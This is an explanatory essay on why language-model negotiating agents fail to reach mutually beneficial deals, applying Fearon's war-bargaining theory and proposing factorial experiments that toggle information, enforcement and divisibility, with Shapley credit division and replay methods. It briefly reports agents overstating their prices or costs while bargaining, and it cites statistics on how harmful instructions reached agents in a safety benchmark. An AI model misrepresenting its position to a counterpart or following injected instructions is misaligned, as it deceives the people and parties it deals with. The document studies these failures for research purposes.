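# Diagnosing AI Bargaining Failures by Switching Information, Enforcement and Divisibility On and Off

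## Why would two agents that could both gain from a deal fail to reach one?

A bargaining failure, or breakdown, is a negotiation that ends without agreement although some available deal would have left both sides better off. Wars, strikes and lawsuits that go to trial are the usual examples, because both sides lose something by fighting and end with an outcome they could have agreed on at the start. Economists and political scientists have studied the problem for decades, and it now also arises among language-model agents, which are large language models that negotiate on instructions from a person or a company.

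One way to find the cause is to remove suspected obstacles in an experiment and see which breakdowns go away. The experimenter can show each side the other's private values, add a program that carries out whatever the two agree, or let them compensate each other in money. The commonly used list of possible obstacles comes from the study of war.

### The bargaining range

A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept rather than have no deal. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both parties prefer to no deal. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language models that haggle over a price, gives a simple example. The buyer can get the item on the open market for $2.00 and the seller can sell it there for $1.00, so any price in between leaves both better off.

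When the alternative to a deal is a fight, each side's reservation value is what it expects to get from fighting. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 whoever wins. A then expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A should refuse any split that gives it less than 50, and B should refuse any split that gives A more than 70. Both sides do better with any split that gives A between 50 and 70 than by fighting. This range is 20 points wide because the two sides would lose a total of 20 points in a fight, and a deal lets them share those points instead.

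The political scientist James Fearon proved the general version in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). If the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, then risk-neutral sides would both accept any deal that gives A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This range is never empty as long as fighting costs anything. The proof assumes that both sides know the true probability of victory, that neither likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided at any point.

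Both sides know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting, so the puzzle is why they don't take one of the splits that avoids the loss. Expecting to come out 50 ahead by fighting doesn't explain why A would fight, since a split at 60 gives A more. Fearon makes this objection to accounts in which wars happen because both sides expect to profit, or because no world government stops them. An explanation has to identify what kept the two from finding a deal inside the range, or from agreeing to it.

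A failure to agree is only puzzling if some price would be acceptable to both sides. If a seller can get $1.20 elsewhere and a buyer can find the same item for $1.00, no such price exists, and walking away is the right result. In *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, a party's walk-away payoff is the value of its best outside option, and it should not accept terms worth less. Some agents break this rule. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of trading between language models, Claude Sonnet 5 agents tried to accept offers that would have lost them money, even though they knew their own value or cost. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of good bargaining, and a refusal is no evidence of bad bargaining until one knows both sides' reservation values. Negotiators usually know only their own, but an experimenter who assigned the values knows both.

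### Fearon's three explanations

Fearon's first explanation is private information that its holder has reason to misstate. He models a crisis as a single demand, which B either accepts or fights. If A knows that fighting would cost B 10, A demands 70 and B, with nothing to gain from a fight, accepts. In a second case, A does not know B's cost and thinks it is 10 with probability 0.4 and 30 with probability 0.6. If B's cost is 30, it expects only 10 from a fight and would accept a demand of 90. If A demands 70, it gets 70 for certain. If A demands 90, it gets 90 with probability 0.6 and a fight worth 50 with probability 0.4, an average of 74. So A demands 90, and the two sides fight with probability 0.4, although any split giving A between 50 and 70 would have suited both.

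B can't credibly tell A its cost, because it would gain by understating it. If B's cost is 30, convincing A that it is 10 would lower A's demand from 90 to 70. A knows this, so it learns nothing from B's claim. Fearon proves that when talk is free and A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war doesn't change. He therefore argues that ignorance alone doesn't explain a breakdown, since both sides would gain from ending it and something must stop them. B can inform A only through a signal too costly for a bluffer to send, such as mobilising an army, and such signals themselves carry a risk of war.

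In one negotiation from *Used Car Salesbots?*, a seller agent that would accept as little as $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". A buyer willing to pay up to $1.60 who believed that would walk away, even though both would gain from a sale at any price between $1.29 and $1.60.

The second explanation is the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side has secrets. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. The same problem can also make a bargaining range useless in the example with the prize of 100. If a surprise attack adds 0.2 to the attacker's chance of winning, striking first is worth 80 − 10 = 70 to A and 60 − 10 = 50 to B. A split that kept both from striking would have to give A at least 70 and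 B at least 50, which is more than the 100 points available. Splits that give A between 50 and 70 are still better for both sides than an open fight, but neither can trust the other to keep to one.

A shift in power over time can also prevent a deal. If A is growing stronger, it can promise B good terms next year, but by then it will be strong enough to demand more and will have reason to do so. B may therefore prefer to fight now. In Fearon's interpretation, the declining side in such a preventive war fears a future attack less than the peace it would later have to accept. Similarly, a buyer who must pay in advance may not do business with a seller beyond the reach of any court, even though both want the sale.

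Third, the prize may be indivisible. If A must have all of the 100 or none of it, the only possible outcomes are 100 and 0, and neither lies between 50 and 70. Two AI agents that each need the only free slot on a computing cluster tonight are in this position. Fearon accepts this logic but doubts that it explains much, because A could take the prize and pay B 40, or the sides could take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. When the parties use none of these devices, he attributes that to something other than indivisibility. In the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War, for example, two candidates could have alternated on the Spanish throne, but nobody proposed it because no one at home would have accepted it. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that a bargaining range exists even when the issue is indivisible. Fearon concludes that there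 are "really only two ways" for rational states to end up at war, through problems of information or commitment.

### Hostility, incompetence and too many good deals

Fearon assumes that both sides are rational, want the prize for themselves, and will agree to a deal that benefits both if nothing blocks it. If any of these assumptions is false, bargaining can fail for another reason.

An agent has hostile preferences if it values the other side's loss for its own sake. Suppose B subtracts A's points from its own. A fight leaves B with 30 and A with 50, which B scores as −20. A split that gives A 60 and B 40 also scores −20, so B will fight over any demand above 60, and the bargaining range shrinks from 50–70 to 50–60. The more weight B puts on hurting A, the closer the upper end comes to 50, and if B cares about nothing else, the range disappears. B's refusal is then correct by its own preferences,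 although an observer who counts only the points will record a breakdown.

Two agents can miss a deal through incompetence, by misreading the rules, their own interests or the offer. In one conversation in *Who Should Know What?*, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents each knew that a mutually profitable price existed, but a safeguard blocked their trade and both got zero. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of agents that negotiate over shared resources, describes two agents that held incompatible beliefs about what a project required. Each treated its own version as authoritative, and they never resolved the difference. This failure didn't require either agent to have a motive to mislead, so it differs from an information problem, though it may look like one.

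The last cause is that the range usually contains many deals, and nothing about the range determines which one the agents reach. For example, A may have committed to accepting no less than 65 out of 100, and B to accepting no less than 45. Both demands are reasonable, but they add up to 110, so no deal can satisfy both. This can happen even when each side knows the other's costs and odds exactly.

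### Which causes better commitment and disclosure can cure

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) applied this scheme to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. They asked whether such systems would be clever enough to avoid costly conflict. Their taxonomy keeps Fearon's information and commitment problems and adds miscoordination, the failure to settle on the same good deal. They treat hostile preferences separately, because conflict may not be costly to an agent that wants it.

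The first two causes could in principle be removed. An AI system might let a counterpart inspect a copy of it, which would show its true willingness to fight, or two systems might jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. This argument rests on a result in game theory. If agents have complete information, can make commitments conditional on each other's commitments, and can randomise together, then any efficient outcome that gives each side more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium, a state in which neither gains by changing its strategy alone. So if every equilibrium of a game involves conflict, the agents must lack complete information, the ability to make such commitments, or the ability to randomise together.

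Even when a deal would benefit both agents, they can fail to coordinate on one. Honesty and enforcement don't rule this out, because an agent may have to commit before it knows what the other has committed to. More commitment power can even make this worse, since it lets agents lock in incompatible demands. Openness also doesn't help against pure spite, or against what Clifton and colleagues call unforgivingness, a preference for punishing the other side indefinitely over settling for anything but one's favoured terms. Milder hostility acts through the other causes of failure, because it narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and so leaves less room for error when information is poor.

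They disagree with Fearon about indivisibility. If rational agents fight over a prize that they cannot split, allocate by lottery or offset with side payments, then no available deal was better for both, and the fight was not inefficient for them. Under the definition of breakdown used above, they were correct to refuse a deal. If a lottery is possible, a dispute between two countries over a holy site becomes a commitment problem, because the loser of the draw has no reason to give up the site unless something binds it to the result.

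They believe the list is exhaustive apart from some implausible edge cases, but their argument is informal and holds only for agents that maximise expected utility. It doesn't cover an agent that tries to accept a losing offer, so incompetence has to stay on the list when the negotiators are language models. Terminology also varies between authors. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "miscoordination" only for failures between agents that share a goal, and "conflict" for failures between agents whose goals differ.

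### What a transcript leaves open

The record of a failed negotiation may not show which of these causes was responsible. In another conversation from *Who Should Know What?*, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller negotiating with a GPT-5.1 buyer refused a final price of 26, and no trade took place. That price would have given the seller 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, so any price between 22.4 and 26.6 would have benefited both. The seller may have been gambling that the buyer could pay more, which would make this an information problem. But if it knew that no further offer could come, refusing gained it nothing, whatever it believed about the buyer, and the refusal looks like a mistake. A seller that didn't want the buyer to gain anything would also have refused. The conversation includes a false claim about cost, but that doesn't show that the claim caused the failure.

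When agents have reasons to misstate their positions, others may not believe even their sincere statements. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but German leaders discounted it because Russia would have said the same thing if it were bluffing. Fearon quotes the German secretary of state, who had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

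One cause of failure can also look like another. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. From the talks alone, it might seem that no compromise over the islands was possible. Fearon instead attributes the refusal to a commitment problem, because the Finns feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more.

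Patterns across many transcripts have the same weakness. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), 330 of 1,080 trials ended without agreement. A pattern the paper labels conflict escalation appeared in all of those trials and in only 2.7% of the trials that ended in agreement. But an agent may escalate whether it has reached its true limit, is bluffing or is negotiating poorly, so the pattern doesn't explain why those trials ended without agreement.

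The agents in *Mind or Message?* (2026) reached agreement in 96.2% of 160 pairings, and their conversations read like competent negotiation. But only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other deal would have helped one side without hurting the other. The average deal left 20.5% of the joint value unrealized, and in 76.6% of deals the agents missed an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. These were bad agreements rather than breakdowns, but no one could have told from the dialogue alone.

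People who debug AI agents have had this difficulty too. *DoVer* (2025) re-annotated a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs and found 14 cases in one part of it where the step or agent at fault was uncertain. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses intervention instead of reading. It reruns a suspect step and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts.

Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that no one can predict whether a particular pair of states will fight, because the deciding variables can't be observed beforehand. In *Testing War In the Error Term*, Coletta and Gartzke (2003) corrected an error in the proof and concluded that large statistical tests of the information explanation would be harder than Gartzke had first thought. It may never be possible to observe those variables before a real war, but in an experiment the researcher sets them and can run the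 same negotiation again with one of them changed.

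## How can switching conditions on and off show which cause is at work?

The experimenter sets the payoffs, so they know in advance whether any deal would suit both sides. If one would and the agents still fail to agree, the experimenter can remove one suspected obstacle, run the same negotiation many more times and compare how often it breaks down with and without that obstacle.

### What the experimenter controls

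Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built a test of this kind for haggling over a price. In each of 1,800 episodes, a program draws both sides' reservation values and the counterpart's urgency and bargaining stance. The agent under test is given only its own reservation value and has to infer the rest from the offers and messages it receives, while the evaluator has all of this information. The counterpart follows fixed rules instead of being a second language model, so any difference between two agents' results in the same episodes comes from the agents.

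Some of these episodes have no price that would suit both sides, and they are worth including in a switch experiment too. If adding enforcement makes agents sign more deals even where every deal would lose one of them money, it is making them accept deals too readily. A rise in agreement elsewhere is then poor evidence that enforcement solved a commitment problem.

Researchers also have to count breakdowns correctly. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, compared free-form negotiation with a structured protocol and at first found a large gap in how often agents agreed. An audit showed that the software reading the transcripts had missed some agreements. After the correction, the agreement rate in free-form talks was about 97%, and most of the gap was gone.

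The three switches correspond to Fearon's three obstacles, and turning a switch on removes its obstacle:

- The information switch shows each side the other's true position. In the example with the prize of 100, A gambled because it could not see B's cost of fighting. If A can see it, it demands 70 when the cost is 10 and 90 when the cost is 30, and B accepts either way.
- The enforcement switch adds a program that carries out whatever the agents sign. If the program rules out a surprise attack, the splits that give A between 50 and 70 become usable again.
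- The divisibility switch lets the agents split the prize or compensate each other in money. If the experimenter offers a lottery instead, it may work only with enforcement on.

Everything else stays the same, including the models, their instructions, the number of messages and who speaks first.

With an all-or-nothing prize and no side payments, there may be no deal that suits both sides, so a refusal isn't strictly a breakdown. To compare conditions fairly, the experimenter can use the same payoffs in all of them, choose payoffs that allow a good deal when all three switches are on, and count every negotiation that ends without agreement as a breakdown. The breakdown rates below follow these rules.

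### What each cause predicts in the eight cells

A factorial design runs all eight combinations, or cells, of the three on/off switches. The table shows the expected result in each cell if a single obstacle is responsible for all the breakdowns. The last column shows the expected results if none of the three obstacles is responsible.

| Switches on | Information problem only | Commitment problem only | Indivisibility only | None of the three |
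|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Breakdown | Breakdown | Breakdown | Breakdown |
| Information | Deal | Breakdown | Breakdown | Breakdown |
| Enforcement | Breakdown | Deal | Breakdown | Breakdown |
| Divisibility | Breakdown | Breakdown | Deal | Breakdown |
| Information and enforcement | Deal | Deal | Breakdown | Breakdown |
| Information and divisibility | Deal | Breakdown | Deal | Breakdown |
| Enforcement and divisibility | Breakdown | Deal | Deal | Breakdown |
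| All three | Deal | Deal | Deal | Breakdown |

If hidden information is the only problem, breakdowns disappear from the four cells where the agents can see each other's positions, and enforcement and side payments make no difference. Breakdowns that persist in all eight cells must have some other cause, such as hostile preferences, incompetence or incompatible demands.

Real results will be less clean than the table. "Breakdown" in the table means that the breakdown rate stays as high as it was with no switch on, which may be well below 100%. In the example where A gambles on B's cost, the rate would be 40% in four cells and zero in the others. Language models also vary from run to run, so each cell needs enough negotiations to distinguish a real difference from noise.

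Researchers already run bargaining experiments in this crossed form. Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, varied enforcement and information with human players. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) crossed three features of a supply-chain negotiation, namely whether the buyer faced high or low demand, who made the first proposal, and how patient the two sides were. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 15 times with each of nine models, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. None of these features was an obstacle in Fearon's sense, but the method is the same.

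The first four rows of the table are enough to tell the four columns apart. An experimenter who was sure that at most one obstacle was present could run only those four conditions. The other four matter because obstacles can occur together.

### Two obstacles at once

Suppose a buyer agent has to pay before delivery and no court can make the seller deliver. The seller also overstates its cost, so its lowest quote is more than the buyer will pay. If the experimenter reveals the true cost, the buyer still won't pay in advance. If the experimenter instead adds an escrow program, which holds the payment until the goods arrive, the quote is still too high. The sale goes through only with both switches on, so an experimenter who tried them one at a time would see no change in the breakdown rate and conclude that neither obstacle mattered.

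*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* describes the same problem in explaining a language model's individual predictions. If two parts of the model do the same job and only one is needed, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a method that removes one part at a time scores both at zero.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the seller is reliable, but the buyer can't tell and nothing enforces delivery. Evidence of the seller's reliability would make the buyer pay, and so would escrow, because the buyer would no longer need to trust the seller. Each switch alone removes every breakdown, so each gets full credit, and the two credits add up to twice the number of breakdowns. *Causal Agent Replay* works through a failure of this type, which happens only if two steps of an agent's run both go wrong. If each step is corrected while the other stays bad, the two effects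 sum to about 2. If the other step is allowed to come out differently as well, they sum to about 0.

Starting with all the switches on and turning them off one at a time reverses the two errors instead of fixing them. The sale with two separate blocks fails again whichever switch is turned off, so both switches get full credit. The sale to the distrustful buyer still goes through when only one switch is off, so neither gets any credit.

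A well-known trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression shows what a partial design leaves out. Watkins and Newbold (2020) discuss it in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*. The trial compared three versions of the therapy: behavioural activation alone (scheduling rewarding activities), activation plus work on negative thoughts, and both of these plus work on deeper beliefs. The versions did about equally well, and some observers concluded that activation alone was enough. But every patient received activation, so the trial could not show what activation did, or what the other parts would have done without it. Watkins and Newbold propose running all eight combinations of the three parts and comparing the four that include activation with the four that don't.

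There is a theoretical reason to expect the effects of information and enforcement to depend on each other. Clifton and colleagues consider a country whose military strength depends on a secret technology. Proving its strength could allow a peaceful settlement but would also expose the secret, so the country would disclose only if the other side committed not to use what it learned. An experimenter who reveals everything without adding enforcement could make an attack more tempting, and the information switch would seem useless or harmful. With enforcement on, the same disclosure could prevent a fight.

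Interactions also occur when researchers add components to language-model agents. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five common additions, including planning instructions, tools and a prompt to reflect on earlier steps. On a question-answering benchmark, adding reflection to tool use lowered a small Llama model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised a larger one's from 0.369 to 0.441. Still, a formula that gave each addition one fixed effect, regardless of which others were present, explained 91.6% of the variation in the small model's scores. Interactions can therefore be minor overall, but Liu had to run the combinations to establish that.

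In a full design, each added switch doubles the number of cells. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components in eight cells instead of sixteen, chosen so that no component's effect was mixed up with an interaction between two others. With three switches, a half-size design of four cells could not separate each switch's effect from the interaction between the other two, and that interaction matters when a negotiation has two obstacles.

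### Dividing the credit in an invented example

The following numbers are invented. They give the breakdown rate in each cell of a three-switch experiment and how far it falls below the 60% rate with all switches off.

| Switches on | Breakdown rate | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 |
| Information | 55% | 5 |
| Enforcement | 50% | 10 |
| Divisibility | 60% | 0 |
| Information and enforcement | 15% | 45 |
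| Information and divisibility | 55% | 5 |
| Enforcement and divisibility | 45% | 15 |
| All three | 10% | 50 |

Turning on all three conditions lowers the failure rate by 50 points. Turning on one at a time lowers it by 5 points for information, 10 for enforcement and 0 for divisibility, a total of only 15. Starting from the last row, where all three are on, turning off information raises the rate by 35 points, enforcement by 45 and divisibility by 5, for a total of 85, far more than the 50 points they remove together.

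The effect of turning on a switch depends on which others are already on. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members, accounts for this by averaging each switch's effect over every order in which the switches could be turned on. Three switches have six possible orders.

| Order of adding | Information adds | Enforcement adds | Divisibility adds |
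|---|---|---|---|
| Information, enforcement, divisibility | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Information, divisibility, enforcement | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| Enforcement, information, divisibility | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| Enforcement, divisibility, information | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| Divisibility, information, enforcement | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| Divisibility, enforcement, information | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| **Average** | **20** | **27.5** | **2.5** |

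Each row adds up to 50, so the averages do too. The remaining 10% is the residual, the breakdown rate with all three switches on, and is not attributed to any of the three.

Weighting the cells directly gives the same averages. Information comes first in two of the six orders, second after enforcement in one, second after divisibility in one, and last in two. Its share is therefore ⅓ × 5 + ⅙ × 35 + ⅙ × 5 + ⅓ × 35 = 20. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend this weighting to economists whose results depend on several interacting inputs. They list four properties that only this rule combines: the shares add up to the whole, the order of the inputs makes no difference, an input that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and the shares scale with the outcome.

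A simpler method is to compare the average breakdown rate with each switch on and off. The four cells with information on have a mean rate of 33.75%, and the four with it off have a mean of 53.75%, a difference of 20 points. The difference is 27.5 points for enforcement and 2.5 for divisibility. These figures match the Shapley values because no part of the effect in this example depends on all three switches together. Suppose instead that three separate obstacles each blocked every deal, so that the rate was 100% in seven cells and zero in the last. The simple average would give each switch 25 points and leave 25 unassigned, while the Shapley value would give each 33.3. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, among averages of this kind, only the Shapley value always adds up to the total.

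The 50 points combine what each switch removes alone with the extra that pairs of switches remove together. Information alone removes 5 points and enforcement alone removes 10. Together they remove 45, which is 30 more than the sum of their separate effects. Divisibility removes none by itself, but with enforcement it removes 5 more than enforcement alone. The Shapley value splits each of these extra reductions equally between the two switches involved, so information gets 5 + 15 = 20 points, enforcement gets 10 + 15 + 2.5 = 27.5, and divisibility gets 2.5.

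### What a share of the credit means

Information's 20 points are an average over the hypothetical orders in which the conditions could be switched on. They don't mean that hidden information caused 20 in every 100 negotiations to fail, or that switching on information alone would prevent 20 breakdowns per hundred. The table shows that it would prevent 5. The table's individual cells are therefore more useful than the averages for deciding what to build. In this example, information and enforcement together remove 45 of the 50 points, and divisibility hardly matters once they are in place.

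Splitting the thirty points equally between information and enforcement is a convention. The points disappear only when both are on, and nothing in the experiment justifies crediting 15 to each. In some settings, adding conditions in a fixed order makes more sense. Zhang and colleagues first give the tested agent the best possible estimate of its counterpart's hidden traits, then the traits themselves, and measure the gain at each step. Knowing the traits includes everything the estimate provides, so the estimate naturally comes first. Disclosure, enforcement and side payments have no such order.

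Shares also depend on the exact intervention. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) assigned credit to individual agents in language-model teams by several methods, including removing an agent, replacing its underlying model and improving its prompt. In teams with a coordinator, removal concentrated the credit on a few roles, while replacement spread it widely. They conclude that an agent's importance depends on the intervention and is not a fixed property of the agent. Similarly, an information switch that reveals only reservation values may be assigned a different share from one that also reveals each side's plans.

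The mix of scenarios also affects which cause appears most important. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examined how harmful instructions reach agents in a safety benchmark. Responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labelled test cases used that route, so the first figure doesn't show that it is more dangerous than the others. An experimenter who writes mostly scenarios with hidden values will likewise find that information explains most of the failures, but we can't infer much from that about how common information problems are elsewhere.

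A share can be negative. In Liu's experiment, planning instructions lowered the average score across combinations, with a Shapley value of −0.029. Enforcement could also have a negative share in bargaining if it let agents lock themselves into incompatible demands. The shares would still add up to the total, but it would no longer make sense to read them as percentages.

Finally, a switch can work for a reason the experimenter didn't have in mind. Watkins and Newbold separate the active part of a therapy from the process through which it works. For example, behavioral activation might relieve depression by changing what patients do or by changing how they think. Similarly, revealing both sides' values might prevent breakdowns because bluffing becomes pointless, or because agents make fewer mistakes when they don't have to estimate those values. Comparing the eight combinations of conditions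 can't distinguish these explanations.

### From a breakdown rate to one failed negotiation

The comparisons so far concern rates, but a company whose purchasing agent lost a particular contract will want to know why that negotiation failed. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) treats these as separate problems in statistics. Comparing groups is enough to learn what an intervention generally does, but learning whether something caused one particular outcome requires asking what would have happened in that case without it, which nobody observed. According to the published version, extra information about the case can narrow the range of defensible answers but generally can't reduce it to one.

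That range can be wide, as in the invented example, where 60 of 100 negotiations fail without any switch and 50 fail with enforcement alone. Enforcement must have prevented at least 10 of the 60 failures, since the total fell by 10, so the chance that it would have prevented a randomly chosen one is at least 17%. But enforcement may also have caused failures among the 40 negotiations that would otherwise have succeeded. If it made all 40 fail, it must have prevented 50 of the original 60 failures, and the chance is 83%. The two failure rates are compatible with any chance between these bounds.

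If enforcement never wrecks a deal that would have succeeded without it, then it would save exactly 10 of the 60 failed deals, so the chance that it would have saved any given one is 17%. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) calls this assumption monotonicity and shows that such ratios can't stand for the probability of causation without it. A large effect still gives a useful lower bound without the assumption. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* shows that when an exposure more than doubles a risk, the probability that it caused a given case is above 50%. In our invented example, turning on both information and enforcement cuts the failure rate from 60% to 15%, so the two together would have saved at least 45 of every 60 failed deals, or 75%.

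Software agents allow a more direct approach, because the experimenter can save a negotiation partway through and continue it more than once. For example, an experimenter could return to the negotiation from *Who Should Know What?* just before the seller refused a profitable final price of 26, and let the seller answer 100 times with nothing changed. Since the model draws its replies partly at random, it might accept in many of those runs, in which case the original refusal was largely bad luck. The experimenter would then run another 100 continuations in which the seller also learns the buyer's limit. If refusals became much rarer, the seller had probably been holding out for money that the buyer didn't have. Otherwise, hidden information did not cause the refusal, and error or hostility would be more likely.

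*Causal Agent Replay* uses the unchanged rerun as its baseline for the same reason. Restarting from an early step also reruns every later step, so a harmless greeting in the second message can appear to matter only because the rerun also regenerates the ultimatum in the sixth. The paper therefore places the cause at the latest step where resampling still changes the outcome. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before one decision fixed, changes only what the model sees at that point, and compares samples of that decision without rerunning the task from the start.

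A replay is only informative if the restored negotiation matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model, in an environment where tools failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools would fail. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final score was the same in all the runs, so checking only the outcome would have missed the error. In a negotiation, the same problem could arise if a random draw decided whether the talks went on for another round. Language models that run on a provider's servers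 also vary between runs, even at settings meant to make them predictable, so the experimenter has to compare many continuations from each version.

The result also depends on when in the negotiation the switch goes on. Two agents with no way to enforce a deal may have hardened their demands by the sixth message, and adding enforcement then may not rescue talks that it would have saved from the start. To measure the full effect of enforcement, the experimenter has to restart from a point before its absence began to shape the conversation. Conversely, revealing the buyer's limit at the last moment might save a negotiation that went wrong because of a misreading in the second message. *ReplayRCA* (2026) says of its own scoring that an intervention that works may coincide with the earliest cause of a failure but need not.

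Asking a language model to read the transcript and judge whether enforcement would have helped may not be a reliable substitute for rerunning the negotiation with enforcement switched on. Lu and colleagues tested a similar shortcut on a planning task in the game Minecraft. They asked models whether a team would still succeed without a given agent, then removed the agent and ran the team. The models were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because they predicted successes that didn't happen, and stronger models were not reliably better.

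Replaying a negotiation from a saved point with one switch changed can miss causes, as any one-at-a-time comparison can. If hidden costs and unenforceable promises were each enough to block the contract, revealing the costs alone or adding escrow alone will not change the result. The experimenter has to continue the negotiation from that point under all eight combinations of the three conditions.

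## What happened when two of the switches were crossed in an experiment?

In February 2011 Kai Quek, then a doctoral student at MIT, had 70 Harvard students play a bargaining game in all four combinations of two switches, enforcement and information. Quek described the experiment in his 2013 thesis and in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015). He calls it the first laboratory study to test Fearon's information and commitment explanations together. The players could always split the prize into whole points, so the experiment did not test indivisibility.

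### The game

Two players, A and B, bargain over 10 points. In stage one, A demands a share, and B either agrees or fights. A fight ends the game and gives each player 5 points, minus 2 for fighting, so both get 3. If B agrees, the game moves to stage two, where A has become stronger. A states its demand again, and B again agrees or fights. A fight now gives A 7 − 2 = 5 points and B only 3 − 2 = 1. If B agrees, they split the 10 points as A demanded, with nothing deducted.

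With enforcement on, the computer freezes A's first demand. A still grows stronger in stage two, but it can't use that strength to demand more. With enforcement off, A can change its demand to anything.

The information switch changed whether players knew their opponent's cost of fighting. Players in the public group knew that the cost was 2 for both sides. Players in the private group knew their own cost and were told that the computer would give their opponent a cost of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4.

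### What each cell should produce

Quek derived his predictions by backward induction, which means working out the last move first and then what a player who foresees that move would do earlier.

In the game without enforcement and with public costs, B gets 1 point from a fight in stage two, so it should accept any demand that leaves it at least 1, and A should demand 9. Quek assumes that a player agrees when fighting would give it the same payoff. If B held out for slightly more, A would demand 8 and leave it 2. In both cases, B gets less by agreeing in stage one than the 3 points it gets by fighting at once, so it fights. Both sides end with 3, although an even split would have given each 5. This is Fearon's commitment problem under shifting power.

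With enforcement, A's first demand is final. B can get 3 by fighting, so A can demand 7 and B should accept without a fight.

If costs are private and enforcement is on, A has to guess. An opponent with a cost of 0 gets 5 from a fight and refuses any demand above 5, while an opponent with a cost of 4 accepts a demand of 9. Suppose A's own cost is 2, so that a fight gives it 3. Its average result depends on its demand:

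| A's demand | Opponents who would fight | A's average points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 5.0 |
| 6 | Cost 0 | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4 |
| 7 | Cost 0 or 1 | 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4 |
| 8 | Cost 0, 1 or 2 | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0 |

A should therefore demand 6 or 7, even though it believes this carries a 20% or 40% chance of a fight. Quek predicted only that the risk in this cell would be above zero. Without enforcement, private costs shouldn't change anything, because B still expects A to leave it fewer than 3 points in stage two, so it fights first.

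### What the students did

Each student played ten rounds, five with enforcement and five without, and stayed in the same information group throughout. The computer matched them with a new opponent every round and never paired the same two players twice under the same conditions, so nobody could build a reputation. The results cover 347 pairings.

| Enforcement | Cost of fighting | Predicted rate of fights | Observed rate |
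|---|---|---|---|
| On | Public | 0% | 17% |
| On | Private | Above 0% | 23% |
| Off | Public | 100% | 63% |
| Off | Private | 100% | 55% |

Enforcement lowered the rate by 46 points when costs were public and by 32 points when they were private. Revealing the costs lowered the rate by 6 points with enforcement on and raised it by 8 points with enforcement off. The effect of enforcement was far too large to be due to chance, but neither effect of information was statistically distinguishable from zero. This pattern matches a commitment problem alone in the eight-cell table above.

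The averaging method from the previous section gives the same answer. The rate falls by 38 points from the cell with both switches off to the cell with both on. Enforcement lowers the rate by 32 points if it is switched on first and by 46 if it is switched on second, an average of 39. Information raises the rate by 8 points if it is switched on first and lowers it by 6 if it is switched on second, so its share of the fall is −1 point.

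The choices inside the game also fit the explanation. Of the 103 fights without enforcement, 89% happened in stage one, before A had grown stronger. When a pair reached stage two, A took back its earlier offer 93% of the time, leaving B with less.

The 63% rate without enforcement is further from the predicted 100% than 17% is from zero, and practice didn't close the gap. The rate without enforcement averaged 65% in the last three of the ten rounds. Some of the peace in these cells came from poor bargaining by B players, many of whom agreed in stage one and then faced higher demands. A student who agreed and saw the demand rise to 8 finished with 2 points, one fewer than they would have received by fighting immediately.

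### The 17% that should have been zero

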